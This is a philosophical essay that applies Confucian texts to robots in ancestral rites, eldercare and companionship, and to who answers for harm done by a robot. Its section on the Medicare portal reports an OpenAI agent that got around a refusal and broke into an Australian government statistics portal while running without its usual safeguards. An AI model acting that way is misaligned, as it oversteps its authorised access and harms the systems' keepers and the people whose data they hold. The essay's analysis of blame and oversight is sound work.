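Elder's concern with honest appearances doesn't cover the person who stays at home. Confucius thought that a sacrifice he missed might as well not have happened (the second half of *Analects* 3.12). To explain why, Zhu Xi imagines a host who is kept away by illness or other business and sends a substitute. The sacrifice takes place, but the host feels that something is missing because he hasn't been able to express his sincerity as if the ancestor were present. Xunzi was similarly careful about who does what. In his description, the chief waiter doesn't lift the wine cup, because the chief sacrificer must do it himself.

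Early ritualists allowed substitutes. According to the *Ji Tong*, a ruler should attend his sacrifices in person but may send someone else when he has good reason, and the rite keeps its meaning because the ruler understands it. A daughter in hospital might therefore send a robot to sweep her father's grave while she watched on a screen and thought about him. On Zhu Xi's explanation, she would miss the same thing if she sent her cousin, since he can't be sincere on her behalf. But the cousin would bring some reverence of his own, so someone at the grave would be sincere. It is reasonable for the robot to do the physical work when the daughter can't go, but not when she is healthy and just finds the cemetery boring.

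The same problem arises in the daily care of the living. *Rituals and machines* draws on Vallor's point that caring is partly know-how. A nurse has to know what a patient needs and how to provide it in a comforting way, and she can learn this only from patients. Carers therefore risk moral deskilling if robots take over conversation and touch as well as lifting. Vallor still welcomes robots that take over only the tasks that overburden human carers.

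Wong accepts this but thinks Vallor treats the loss too much as a problem for individuals. Rites define what counts as caring for someone properly, so if robots lead a community to neglect its rites of care, caring itself loses some of its meaning. Wong would use the rites to decide which tasks people must keep for themselves and which ones robots may help with. He admits that rites change slowly and may not keep up with new machines, though communities have revised them before. He describes how people could lose moral skill but does not measure whether anyone has, and his example of children becoming rude from talking to voice assistants is a suggestion from other writers.

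Authors disagree about whether a robot can carry out a child's duty to a parent:

- *Realization and Limitation of Filial Piety by Robot Nursing* (2023) divides filial piety into supporting, respecting and obeying one's parents, and claims that robot nursing can already basically meet all three requirements. It gives robots the role of helpers.
- *The Realization and Limitations of “Filial Piety Ethics” in Robotic Caregiving* makes a similar match between levels of care and filial duties. It warns that the emotional tie with a robot is illusory, that responsibility becomes unclear, and that robots may lead people to treat the elderly as objects.
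- *Confucianism and the Ethics of Social Robots in Eldercare* (2023) argues that the existing arguments fail to justify such robots on Confucian grounds. It doesn't reject them altogether, and proposes a three-part protocol for institutions whose patients follow a Confucian way of life.
- *Family caring for the elderly during the pandemic in Hong Kong* isn't about robots. It holds that caring for parents is essential to the child's own moral formation, whatever produces the most benefit overall.

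The claim that a robot can already provide respect is hard to reconcile with *Analects* 2.7, where Confucius says that support without reverence is not enough. Bao Xian took the passage to mean that dogs and horses support *people*, since dogs guard the house and horses do heavy work, but they do it without reverence. This reading closely fits a care robot, which may support an old woman very well but does so without reverence.

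The passage is about the son, however, and a robot can't be unfilial because it has no parents. Suppose a son with a bad back buys a machine to lift his mother out of bed, then eats breakfast with her. He has delegated only physical labor, which a horse could also provide. If he buys the same machine so that he can stop visiting, he is only keeping her fed. Care ethicists outside the Confucian tradition reach a similar view, and a Santa Clara University article on carebots argues that children owe care to the parents who raised them and that a machine can't fully replace it.

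This makes the argument about moral formation more persuasive than the argument that robots give poor care. Better engineering could make a robot less clumsy or cold, but it would not make the son more humane on the mornings when he stayed away.

### How worshippers receive robots

Researchers can test whether people respond to a machine as they would to a human officiant. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) tested this with preachers in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. They started from the theory that people pick up beliefs from those who make sacrifices they would be unlikely to make if they didn't believe, such as a priest who gives up marriage. A robot can't feel the loss of anything it gives up.

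Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar, in the form of the deity of mercy, delivers a 25-minute sermon. The team surveyed 398 visitors as they left either Mindar's hall or the human preacher's, gave each 1,000 yen, and let them donate any part of it. Of those who heard Mindar, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who heard the human. The visitors weren't randomly assigned, and the sermons differed. Mindar's audience was also less likely to believe in a god (39% against 62%), but the gap in donations remained after the team adjusted for this.

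The second study was an experiment with 239 visitors to a Taoist temple in Singapore. On randomly chosen days, a robot preached instead of a human, using the same text from the *Tao Te Ching*. People who heard the robot donated less and were less willing to hand out flyers. They also rated both the preacher and the temple as less credible, so using the robot seems to have lowered their opinion of the people who ran the temple. They were also less inclined to pass on the sermon's message, though this difference was barely significant (p = .049).

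In the third study, 274 Christians read the same sermon online, and some were told that an AI program had written it. Those readers expected to feel less religious commitment if they heard it at their own place of worship, averaging 5.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.4 for the others. In the team's statistical model, the AI seemed less credible and less likable because people thought it had less of a mind.

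These results don't show that people wanted the preacher to feel something. The team measured perceived mind with one item on thinking and planning and another on hunger and thirst, and answers to the two were too similar to separate. The credibility scale also included an item on whether the preacher believed the sermon, so anyone who thought a robot had no beliefs was bound to score it badly. An invocator, unlike a preacher, only has to speak for people and doesn't have to persuade them. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether people consider a ritual less successful when a machine takes part, the question that would matter most for a sacrifice.

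In *A blessing or a burden?* (2025), an interview study about using a social robot in a church, one worker thought that congregants would be "horrified" by a robot giving a sermon. Others could imagine it helping visitors who were too nervous to ask a person a basic question. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), people who discussed AI tools for prayer liked having a private and impartial assistant, but some worried that it could come between them and God.

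Hindu participants in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) were more troubled when AI simulated a deity's presence or voice than when it depicted one. One participant objected to meeting the divine "on demand", because such encounters get their meaning from devotion and preparation. An early Confucian worshipper who prepared by spending days fasting and thinking about his parents would probably have shared this objection.

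*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of 695 Americans in total, in which more religious people sought moral advice from chatbots more often than less religious people did. The main statistical explanation was that they sought moral advice more often from many sources, and a smaller part was that they gave AI more authority on moral matters. These results need not conflict with the points above, because someone may ask a chatbot for advice without wanting it to lead a service.

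On this evidence, people accept machines more readily as private aids than in places where they expect the speaker to mean what is said. This fits the distinction between a vessel and an officiant. However, most participants belonged to other traditions, and none of the studies observed an ancestral sacrifice.

### What would show that a robot feels

People can wrongly believe that a robot feels or that it doesn't, and in 2026 scientists can't correct them with much confidence. Language models talk fluently about grief, but they learned from so much human writing about it that they would probably talk this way whether or not they felt anything. Researchers can also look for internal states that appear in sad situations, then strengthen or weaken them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Such an experiment could show that a state plays some of the role that sadness plays in people.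 It couldn't show that the state feels like anything to the model, unless functionalism is true and a feeling is nothing more than the role it plays.

To settle whether a robot feels anything, researchers would need a theory of which processes produce feeling. The theory would have to fit the independent evidence from people and animals, and also give a definite answer for machines built very differently. Even then, a family who wanted a robot as their invocator would need to know what it felt, since it might be pleased to have finished its announcement without a mistake but feel no reverence for their grandfather.

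## How a robot should be treated if it is only a tool

Even if the family decides that their robot feels nothing and is only a tool, there may still be limits on how they should treat it. The *Record of Rites* has strict rules for objects that nobody believed could feel, some of which an owner must follow even when he is poor or freezing.

### Keeping and discarding vessels

*The Li Ki* requires the head of a clan who is equipping his household to provide the vessels of sacrifice first, then the animals for sacrifice, and the dishes for his own meals last. The Chinese Text Project's *Wang Zhi*, a chapter on the regulations of the early kings, similarly forbids a great officer to make vessels for his private use before he has made those for sacrifice. Neither passage gives a reason, but a man who ate from new dishes while he had none for his father's offerings would be serving himself before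 his father. Men without income from land didn't have to provide sacrificial vessels, so the rule sets an order of priority without requiring men to spend money they don't have.

A gentleman, "though poor, will not sell his vessels of sacrifice", and he won't wear his sacrificial robes to keep warm. Zheng Xuan explained these rules as extending reverence for the spirits. Since even poverty doesn't justify selling the vessels, the gentleman is more like their trustee than their owner, looking after them for his ancestors and for the sons who will use them next.

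The *Wang Zhi* also bans selling temple vessels, jade tokens of rank, carriages given by the king, sacrificial animals and weapons in the market. Zheng Xuan's reason here is that common people shouldn't own such honoured things. The ban therefore protects rank, which was also Confucius's concern when he complained about the officer who hung his bells like a lord. A modern family can ignore that reason and still accept the one about the ancestors.

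The rule on lending is less clear. The *Wang Zhi* says that a great officer does not *jia* 假 his sacrificial vessels, and the verb can mean "borrow", as Legge translated it, or "lend". The Chinese Text Project's passage on the king's ploughing suggests why borrowing would be a fault. It equates reverence with doing one's utmost in person, and a man who borrows his dishes has left part of the work to a neighbour. "Lend" would fit Confucius's warning that a ruler must never lend vessels and titles, which uses the same verb. But another chapter of the *Record of Rites* criticises great officers who never need to borrow, apparently because a complete set of vessels was too grand for them.

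An officer who left his state couldn't take his vessels across the border. According to the *Record of Rites*, a great officer should leave them with another great officer, and a lower officer with another lower officer. So even under a strict ban on lending, an owner could leave his vessels with someone else for safekeeping, as long as that person was entitled to use them.

*The Lĩ Kĩ* requires people to burn worn-out sacrificial robes, but to bury worn-out sacrificial vessels, old divining stalks and sacrificial animals that have died. Zheng Xuan thought that both methods stopped people from treating the objects disrespectfully. He explained that people burn the robes because these belonged to the worshippers who wore them, who have certainly finished with them. They bury the vessels because the spirits also had a share in these, and nobody knows what the spirits may do with them.

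Ordinary implements had no such protection. The *Wang Zhi* bans the sale of implements that don't meet the prescribed measurements, which protects the buyer from a bad plough. The owner of a good plough can lend it, sell it or chop it up for firewood.

A person has less freedom with other people's things than with his own. In the *Record of Rites*, a man carrying his lord's belongings should look as if he can hardly bear their weight, even if they are light. An officer exercising the ruler's horses faces punishment if he looks at their teeth to judge their age. This presumably doesn't harm the horses, so the offence must be against the ruler.

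### One robot under three descriptions

These rules can apply to a single robot whose role changes. This comparison is an inference from the rules, and none of the modern authors discussed here makes it.

A family buys a two-armed robot on wheels to carry dishes at home. Some years later they consecrate it for the spring rite in their ancestral hall. After the grandfather dies, they install his name on it with a proper ceremony, and it takes the place of his tablet. The hardware stays the same throughout.

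| | Household tool | Temple implement | Seat of an ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May someone kick it in a test? | Yes, if the owner agrees | Only before its consecration | No |
| May the family sell it? | Yes, if it works properly | No, even in poverty | No |
| May they lend it? | Yes | Only for safekeeping, to someone entitled to use it | No |
| May they reset it? | Yes | Yes, if it can still do its part in the rite | Yes, if the ancestor's name remains |
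| May they copy it? | Yes, if the software licence allows | Yes, but the copy needs its own consecration | No |
| May they scrap it? | Yes | No, they should bury it | No, they should bury it at the grave |
| Who is wronged if someone mistreats it? | The owner | The worshippers and the ancestors they serve | The ancestor and his descendants |

Kicking a kitchen robot to test its balance, as engineers do with Atlas, is no worse than bending a new knife to test the steel. A temple robot needs testing too, just as the host at an ancestral sacrifice inspected his vessels the evening before. But the family can test its balance by having it carry a tray of water. A cousin who kicked it in the hall would show contempt for the rite, even if the kick also tested its balance.

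The difference between the household and the temple also affects how the robot can be used on other days. If a man can't wear his sacrificial robes to keep warm, he presumably shouldn't use his sacrificial robot to wash dishes. A family that wants one robot for both jobs would have to treat it as ordinary household equipment that is also used in the hall, without the protection in the second column.

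Resetting a robot is harder to judge because bronze dishes have no memory to erase. Erasing the kitchen robot's map of the house only inconveniences whoever has to teach it again. For the robot that serves as the ancestor's seat, the closest precedent is Cheng Yi's tablet, which has a rewritable front and a permanent inscription inside. So the family could probably update the robot's software as long as it still bore the grandfather's name. If it also held recordings of his stories, deleting them would be a loss to his relatives, just as burning his letters would be.

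The *Record of Rites* comes close to discussing copies when Master Zeng asks whether a temple may have two tablets. Confucius answers that heaven doesn't have two suns, and traces the practice to Duke Huan of Qi, who was often at war in the seventh century BCE. The duke had a substitute tablet made to take on campaign, then stored it in the temple when he came home. A family could easily repeat his mistake by keeping a grandfather in the ancestral hall and running a second copy of him elsewhere. Copying a temple implement doesn't raise this problem, because sacrificial dishes often came in sets.

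Burying a robot with its lithium battery could start a fire or poison the soil. If Zheng Xuan was right that burial was meant to prevent disrespect, the family could remove the battery, have a recycler destroy the rest, and bury a token part. They shouldn't sell parts, such as the arms, for everyday use.

The last row of the table depends on whom people have in mind when they deal with the robot. The worshipper in the Chinese Text Project's *Ji Yi* seems to see his dead parent where the tablet stands, so hitting a robot that stood there would insult the parent. Hitting the same robot in the kitchen would wrong its owner at most, though it might also coarsen the person who hits it. The row doesn't include any wrong to the robot itself.

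### A tool in a partner's place

Describing a robot as a household tool becomes controversial when it takes the place of a husband or wife. Chinese philosophers have recently argued about companion and sex robots. Most agree that such a machine is a tool, but they disagree about what its owner may use it for.

*Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?* (Qiu and Cheng, 2025) summarises and then rejects Fang Xudong's 2024 Confucian defence of companion robots. Fang takes the traditional virtues of a wife to be gentleness, obedience and loyalty, and thinks programmers can give a robot all three. He argues that demanding servitude from a woman treats her as an object, but a robot already is an object, so ordering it about wrongs nobody. Confucians have long been accused of oppressing women, and he thinks they can answer this criticism by demanding obedience from machines instead.

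If the robot is only a tool, Fang is right that giving it orders doesn't wrong it. But he also needs it to have a wife's virtues, and a tool can't be loyal or obedient. His proposal also doesn't answer the critics of Confucianism, who objected to the ideal of the submissive wife as well as to its effects on particular women. A man who buys a machine that embodies this ideal still holds the ideal, and he may apply it to women he meets.

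Qiu and Cheng first object that Fang presents what some men want in a spouse as what everyone wants. They cite a survey in which 35.3% of Chinese women aged 18 to 29 preferred companion robots for non-sexual emotional bonds, compared with 33.3% of men. A gap of two percentage points is weak evidence of a difference between men and women. Even a large gap would show only what people want to buy, whereas Fang was arguing about what Confucians can approve.

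They also accuse him of getting the history wrong. They say early Confucians put respect at the centre of marriage, which is why a bridegroom wore his ceremonial cap and went in person to fetch the bride. They date the doctrine that a husband guides his wife to after the Han dynasty. This corrects Fang's emphasis, but it makes the early texts sound more egalitarian than they are. Fang could have cited Mencius, who centuries before the end of the Han described a mother telling her daughter on her wedding day not to disobey her husband, and called compliance the way of wives and concubines (3B2).

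Qiu and Cheng cite two other critics, who object that he takes obedience out of context. Wang Pei thinks his position is closer to individualism than to Confucianism, because it helps people escape real relationships. Chen Ming argues that a wife's virtue belongs to the continuation of the family, and a robot can't have children. Qiu and Cheng agree, and add that couples also pass on affection and moral education to the next generation. But making children essential seems to exclude childless marriages and widows who remarry at seventy. Wang Pei's objection avoids this problem, because a childless marriage is still a real relationship.

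Qiu and Cheng's own main argument is about sincerity. Someone in love with a robot wants it to be a person who returns the affection, but knows that it is a machine. Qiu and Cheng think that living with this conflict is self-deception, which an exemplary person must avoid. Their argument counts against treating the robot as a lover, but not against using it as a device, because someone who never pretends that the robot loves him is not deceiving himself.

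They add that manufacturers can mass-produce companion robots and owners can copy, reset or share them, whereas the bond between spouses is supposed to be exclusive and irreplaceable. After a quarrel, a husband has to apologise or wait for his wife to calm down, but a robot's owner can erase the robot's memory of it. This objection depends partly on design, since a manufacturer could sell a robot that nobody can reset or copy, though such a robot might still not care about the quarrels it remembers.

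Qiu and Cheng are much more permissive about housework. They say Confucians may employ things but should not let things employ them, and they would welcome robots that clean and wash dishes, especially because working women often still do most of the housework. Their condition is that couples spend the time they save on each other and the family. A couple who just work longer hours have misused the robot, even if they haven't damaged it. This condition is demanding, since people don't ask couples to account for the time they save with a washing machine.

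Qiu and Cheng are less consistent about sex. They insist that the robot is a thing and not a partner, but they also say that a married person who turns to it for intimacy brings a covert form of polygamy into the marriage, which would make the robot a second spouse. A better objection would be that the neglect wrongs the human spouse, who would have a similar complaint about a partner who spent every evening playing a video game.

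In *Sexual tools rather than perfect partners*, Xu (2024) defends a position close to theirs while discussing a book by Fan Ruiping. Fan holds that sex robots may be acceptable instruments for people with special needs, such as disabled older people, but can't be partners and shouldn't be seen as such. Fan adds that a good society wouldn't leave old people with only robots, and would help them meet other people.

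Xu considers a future robot that works as nanny, cook, driver, friend and lover, and asks why it wouldn't be a perfect partner. He answers that no number of functions makes a partnership, which rests on mutual trust, respect and tolerance. He observes that the robot is valuable to its owner partly because the owner can summon it, dismiss it and take out his temper on it without having to care about its welfare. The owner also can't learn respect from the robot, and Confucians think that people acquire virtues such as respect by dealing with others who have claims on them.

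This is the best argument in the debate, because it explains why the features that make the robot convenient also make it a bad partner. It doesn't show that using one is wrong. People don't learn respect from a dishwasher either, and they can learn it elsewhere. The argument counts against using the robot only when the robot displaces human relationships, a danger Xu recognises. His remedies include warnings to users and better opportunities to meet people. The warnings seem too weak, because he expects many people to find the robot very hard to resist.

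Xu also discusses whether a married person could use such a robot regularly. A defender might point out that Confucians tolerated concubines, and a tool should threaten a marriage less than another woman would. Xu replies that custom allowed concubines only for particular reasons, such as a wife's infertility, and that modern Confucians support monogamy. He would judge the robot by its effect on the couple. Regular use would probably harm them, but temporary use might help if one of them were ill. This is sensible, though it leaves couples to predict the effect themselves.

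Weng Ruoyu, another scholar Xu discusses, rejects humanoid sex robots altogether, citing Confucius's curse on the maker of burial figures. Weng thinks that the human form expresses human dignity, so using a likeness of it for sex is disrespectful. This objection wouldn't apply to a device that didn't look human.

### Funerals for robot dogs

Some owners already mark the end of a tool's use with a ceremony. Sony stopped repairing its original Aibo robot dogs in 2014. From 2015, priests at Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, held funerals for hundreds of them, with incense and chanted sutras. The funerals follow a Japanese Buddhist custom of holding services for worn-out belongings such as needles and dolls, so they aren't evidence of what the Confucian *Record of Rites* requires.

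The Aibo funerals also had nearly the opposite purpose to the burial of a sacrificial vessel. After the service, a repair company took many of the dogs apart and used the pieces to fix other Aibos. Zheng Xuan thought people buried vessels so that no one would use them disrespectfully, whereas the funerals let owners say goodbye so that technicians could reuse the parts with a clear conscience.

A closer Confucian precedent is the burial of Confucius's own dog, described in the *Record of Rites*. When the dog died, he asked Zigong to bury it. He had heard that people should save old carriage covers for burying dogs, but he was too poor to have one, so he offered his own mat and told Zigong to keep the dog's head from sinking into the soil. The dog had no place in a sacrifice, but Confucius still thought he owed it something after it was no longer useful. An Aibo's owner might feel the same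 about the robot, although the dog had been able to feel pleasure and an Aibo that is only a tool cannot.

### If the robot has interests

Xu's owner may disregard the robot's welfare only if the robot has none. A robot has interests, in the relevant sense, if things can go well or badly for the robot itself. If researchers found good evidence that resetting a robot was bad *for the robot*, it would belong in the last row of the table under all three descriptions.

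The household column would then need the most changes, since under it an owner may reset, copy and scrap the machine as he pleases. Moving the robot to the temple would not solve the problem, because burial is a respectful end for a cracked dish but not for something that would be better off continuing to exist. A family could use the rules for vessels to decide whether a second tablet is proper, but not whether deleting one of two copies of a robot would harm anyone.

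Early ritualists limited what people could do to the living things they used. The *Wang Zhi* (Chinese Text Project) forbids hunters to take fawns or eggs, kill pregnant animals or overturn nests, and Legge translates its description of hunting without the rules as "cruelty to the creatures of Heaven". These limits still allow a great deal of killing, and some may have been meant to preserve the supply of game, but they at least concern creatures that can be harmed.

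The robot's request not to be reset would not settle the matter. In *The Lĩ Kĩ*, the *Record of Rites* says "The parrot can speak, and yet is nothing more than a bird" to argue that people who ignore the rites are no better than beasts. But a parrot can be hungry or frightened whether or not it understands the words it repeats. If a robot had even such simple interests, its owner would owe something to the robot itself, and he couldn't learn what from the rules for dishes.

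## Who answers for what a robot does if it is only a tool

If the robot in the ancestral hall is only a tool and it runs over an aunt's foot, a human being has to answer for the injury, but it may not be obvious who. Early Confucians never discussed machines that act by themselves, but they did discuss people who blamed something else for harm they should have prevented.

### The weapon and the tiger

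King Hui of Liang told Mencius that he did more than his neighbours in bad years because he moved people out of the famine district and grain into it (1A3). Mencius replied that the king's dogs and pigs were eating food meant for people, and that his granaries stayed shut while people starved on the roads. When they died, the king blamed the harvest. Mencius compared this to stabbing a man and saying, "It was not I; it was the weapon" (*Liang Hui Wang I*, Chinese Text Project translation).

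A sword can't take any of the blame away from the person who uses it. Mencius compared a king who blamed the harvest for his people's deaths to a man who stabs someone and blames the weapon. The king hadn't caused the bad harvest, but Mencius blamed him because he had grain and didn't hand it out. The comparison therefore applies to someone who lets harm happen as well as to someone who causes it.

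*Analects* 16.1 is about people with less power than a king. The head of the Ji family, which dominated the state of Lu, plans to attack a small dependent territory. Two disciples who serve him, Ran You and Zilu, tell Confucius, who asks Ran You whether he isn't the one at fault. Ran You answers that their master wants the attack and neither of them does. Confucius replies that a minister who can't do his job should leave it. He then asks "whose is the fault?" when a tiger escapes from its cage or a piece of jade breaks in its case (Legge's translation, in Standard Ebooks' *Ke She*). Confucius doesn't answer the question, but Zhu Xi writes in his commentary that the people in charge of keeping such things can't refuse the blame.

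The keeper never wanted the tiger to escape, but that is no defence. He is at fault for what he allowed the tiger to do, unlike the man with the sword, who is at fault for using it.

An owner who orders a robot to throw a pan at a guest is like the man with the sword. Suppose instead that he tells it to clear the table quickly, and it knocks over a child in its way. Blaming the robot would be a poor excuse, but he didn't push her either. It makes more sense to ask, as Confucius did about the tiger, why anyone let the robot move at that speed near children. On Li's reading of *Analects* 2.12, a vessel passively fills its role. A robot like this doesn't fit that description, but a tiger isn't passive either, and nobody holds it responsible.

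The tiger in Confucius's comparison stands for a human being, the head of the Ji family, whom Ran You served. Blaming Ran You doesn't clear his master, so the comparison shows that a keeper can be at fault without showing that what he keeps is blameless. But if a robot is only a tool, it can't share the blame as Ran You's master could.

### The potter's share

Unlike a tiger, a robot has a maker. In chapter 23 of the *Xunzi*, Xunzi says that the vessel a potter shapes from clay comes from the potter's deliberate work, not from his inborn nature. He uses this to explain the origin of the rites, which he thinks the sages made in much the same way. The clay doesn't shape itself in this comparison, so it gets no credit for the result.

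If an engineer programs a robot to hold out each dish with both hands, she deserves credit for its good manners, just as a potter does for a watertight jar. She is also responsible if the robot is rude, as the potter is if the jar leaks. So a company that advertises its robot's courtesy as good engineering can't blame the robot for its rudeness.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a robot is trained, because nobody writes down each courteous movement. JeeLoo Liu suggests that programmers set up an environment for a machine to learn in, which makes their role more like a teacher's than a potter's. In *The Nature of Man is Evil*, Xunzi expects both the teacher and the learner to do some of the work. His example is a hungry man who sees food and lets others eat first, against his own feelings. Both the man and his teacher deserve some credit for this.

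A language model probably doesn't make a similar effort. Unless it has contrary wishes to overcome, the credit for its good conduct still belongs to the developers who trained it, even though they didn't choose each action.

The material may limit what developers can achieve. When the philosopher Gaozi compared making people humane to making cups from willow wood, Mencius asked whether the carver could follow the willow's nature or had to damage it (6A1). A language model's material is a vast amount of human writing, which contains habits that its developers didn't put there. But developers do choose which writing to train on, as a carver chooses his wood.

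Training a model probably affects the maker's duties more than whether she is responsible. A programmer can read the rule she wrote, but someone who trains a model has to test it to find out what it learned. She should therefore test it for longer before selling it, as a potter should keep water in a jar for longer if she can't tell by looking whether it is sound.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a government website in Australia. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. No published author applies these three texts to the incident, so the comparison here is an inference.

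According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company learned of the breach in August and told the government in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying, "We should have handled our responsibilities better."

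The user, meaning whoever gave the agent its task, asked a question about medical spending that anyone could innocently ask a chatbot. Asking it isn't like stabbing someone, so the user is at fault only if he knew, or should have known, that this agent might force its way in.

Mencius's comparison still rules out blaming the weapon as a defence. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend", which may well be true. If the company had said only this, it would have come close to using that defence. Kwon didn't rely on it at the hearing.

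OpenAI has more to answer for as the keeper. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The company noticed the breach only when it reviewed past runs, in a review it began after its agents had also attacked the technology firm Hugging Face. It then waited about four weeks before emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon explains that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agrees that without the email, the breach might never have come to light. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting it, but a keeper shouldn't take weeks to warn the people at risk.

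Mencius's distinction between being unable to act and not acting helps to judge such delays (1A7). His examples are a man who says he can't jump over the sea with a mountain under his arm, which is true, and a man who says he can't break off a branch for an elder, when he just doesn't do it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet. This allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. Since the company had this monitoring in place within two months of finding the Medicare breach, monitoring seems to have been more like breaking the branch. Although precautions look easier once people know what to watch for, the company already put safeguards on its public models, so it knew in June that models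 could need restraining.

OpenAI also made the model, and its training produced one that responded to a refusal by looking for a way around it. A potter is responsible for a leaking jar even if she doesn't yet know whether the clay or the firing caused the leak, because she chose both.

One company was therefore user, keeper and maker, so it had nobody else to blame. Responsibility will often be harder to assign. If a hospital had licensed the model and switched off its safeguards, the hospital would deserve most of the keeper's blame. If the safeguards had failed as supplied, the maker would deserve more of the blame.

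The Australian agency was also a keeper, because the files were in its care like the jade in its case. The portal was old, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected system. Staff took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. These are real faults, but they don't excuse someone who lets a tiger out. The deputy prime minister described the impact as "relatively minor", so the blame should be in proportion.

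### Which human being

China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, quoted by Di Toro, state that "humans are the ultimately responsible entities", which rules out blaming the machine. This agrees with Mencius about the weapon, but doesn't identify which human is responsible. Under the norms, makers, keepers and users should all practise self-reflection and self-discipline throughout an AI system's life, but each may leave the work to the others. A 2019 Chinese report, which Di Toro also discusses, offers a more useful principle, that responsibility should match authority. Someone who had the power to stop the agent would then have more to answer for than someone who only typed in the question.

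Self-reflection may not be enough either. Ran You had apparently concluded that he wasn't to blame. When Confucius challenged him, he changed his defence and argued that the territory was strong and would threaten the Ji family's descendants. Confucius answered that the exemplary person hates it when people invent reasons for what they want instead of admitting that they want it. Ran You needed someone else to question him, and a company may need a regulator or a parliamentary committee for the same reason.

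Employees may also have a keeper's duty. Ran You couldn't give orders to the head of the Ji family, but Confucius still blamed him because he had kept his post. By that standard, an engineer who knows that a test lacks safeguards, and can't get anyone to add them, should refuse to run it or resign. But Confucius was talking to senior ministers, and this is a lot to ask of a junior employee.

In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, the political theorist Daniel Bell (2026) considers what machines should free people to do, combining a Confucian ideal of humane relationships with a Marxist ideal of creative work. He thinks Confucians will welcome self-driving cars because they let people talk to their loved ones instead of driving.

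Bell writes about design, but his example also affects who is to blame. If a mother is talking with her son when the car hits a cyclist, she isn't like the man with the sword. Someone else must have taken over the duty to watch the road, presumably the manufacturer or the company that runs the car. If no one has, she isn't really free to stop paying attention.

Bell also suggests making care robots ugly, so that people are less likely to become attached to them. This might also make families more likely to hold manufacturers responsible. If a charming robot drops a patient and apologizes, the family may forgive it and forget to ask what its manufacturer did wrong.

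### When nobody could have known

Treating every robot as a tool faces a serious objection. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers may be unable to predict what they will do, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. Blaming a tool makes no sense either, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

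One reply is that a keeper doesn't have to foresee the exact accident to be responsible for it. He knows that tigers bite, though he may not know when his will get out or whom it will bite. Similarly, a developer can know that an agent with internet access might enter a system without permission, even if nobody could have guessed that it would be a health portal in Australia.

The Australian government has since moved toward this view. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent's actions broke no existing law, but officials will consider a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they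 didn't know the computer was loaded. He compares the computer to a weapon and describes a keeper's duty, since someone who leaves a loaded gun lying around is at fault even if he never touches the trigger.

This reply is weaker when nobody knows what kind of animal is in the cage. If every expert had good reason to think a system was harmless, its keeper may have done nothing wrong when it causes harm. This can leave a gap in blame, which will be widest for new kinds of system and should shrink after the first public incident, because later keepers can't claim the same ignorance.

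Even when nobody is at fault for the damage, somebody may still have to put it right. Mencius blamed King Hui for keeping the granaries shut after bad weather, but not for the weather itself, which the king could neither foresee nor control. A developer whose agent does unforeseeable damage would likewise owe the victims a quick warning and help with repairs. Many legal systems already make people pay for some kinds of damage without proof of fault. Such duties answer most of the practical worry about a gap in responsibility, though they won't satisfy a victim who wants somebody to be guilty.

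### Evidence that would change the answer

Getting around a refusal doesn't show that the agent had aims of its own, since OpenAI had given it the question. A tiger can also find a way out of a badly built cage. Evidence that the agent understood the refusal as a prohibition would matter more.

Researchers could look for such evidence by giving an agent the same task many times and varying the obstacle. In some runs a technical fault would make a file unavailable, and in others a notice would forbid outsiders to read it. An agent that tried to get around both the same way would be treating the rule as another obstacle. The result would be more interesting if the agent worked around the fault but obeyed the notice, even when obeying lowered its score and nothing suggested that anyone was watching.

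Training could also produce this behaviour, so the credit might still belong to the maker. An agent would provide better evidence if it responded sensibly to moral reasons unlike any in its training and kept to its judgement when a user pressed it to do otherwise. That might not settle whether the agent deserved blame, but it would make "only a tool" a poor description.

Such an agent would be more like Ran You than like the tiger. Ran You understood what his master, the head of the Ji family, was planning, said he didn't want it, and went along with it. Confucius blamed him but didn't excuse his master. If there were evidence that a robot had agency, it would similarly share responsibility with the people who made it and put it to work. A company that used this evidence to blame its robot for an accident would still have to explain why it had left the robot unsupervised.
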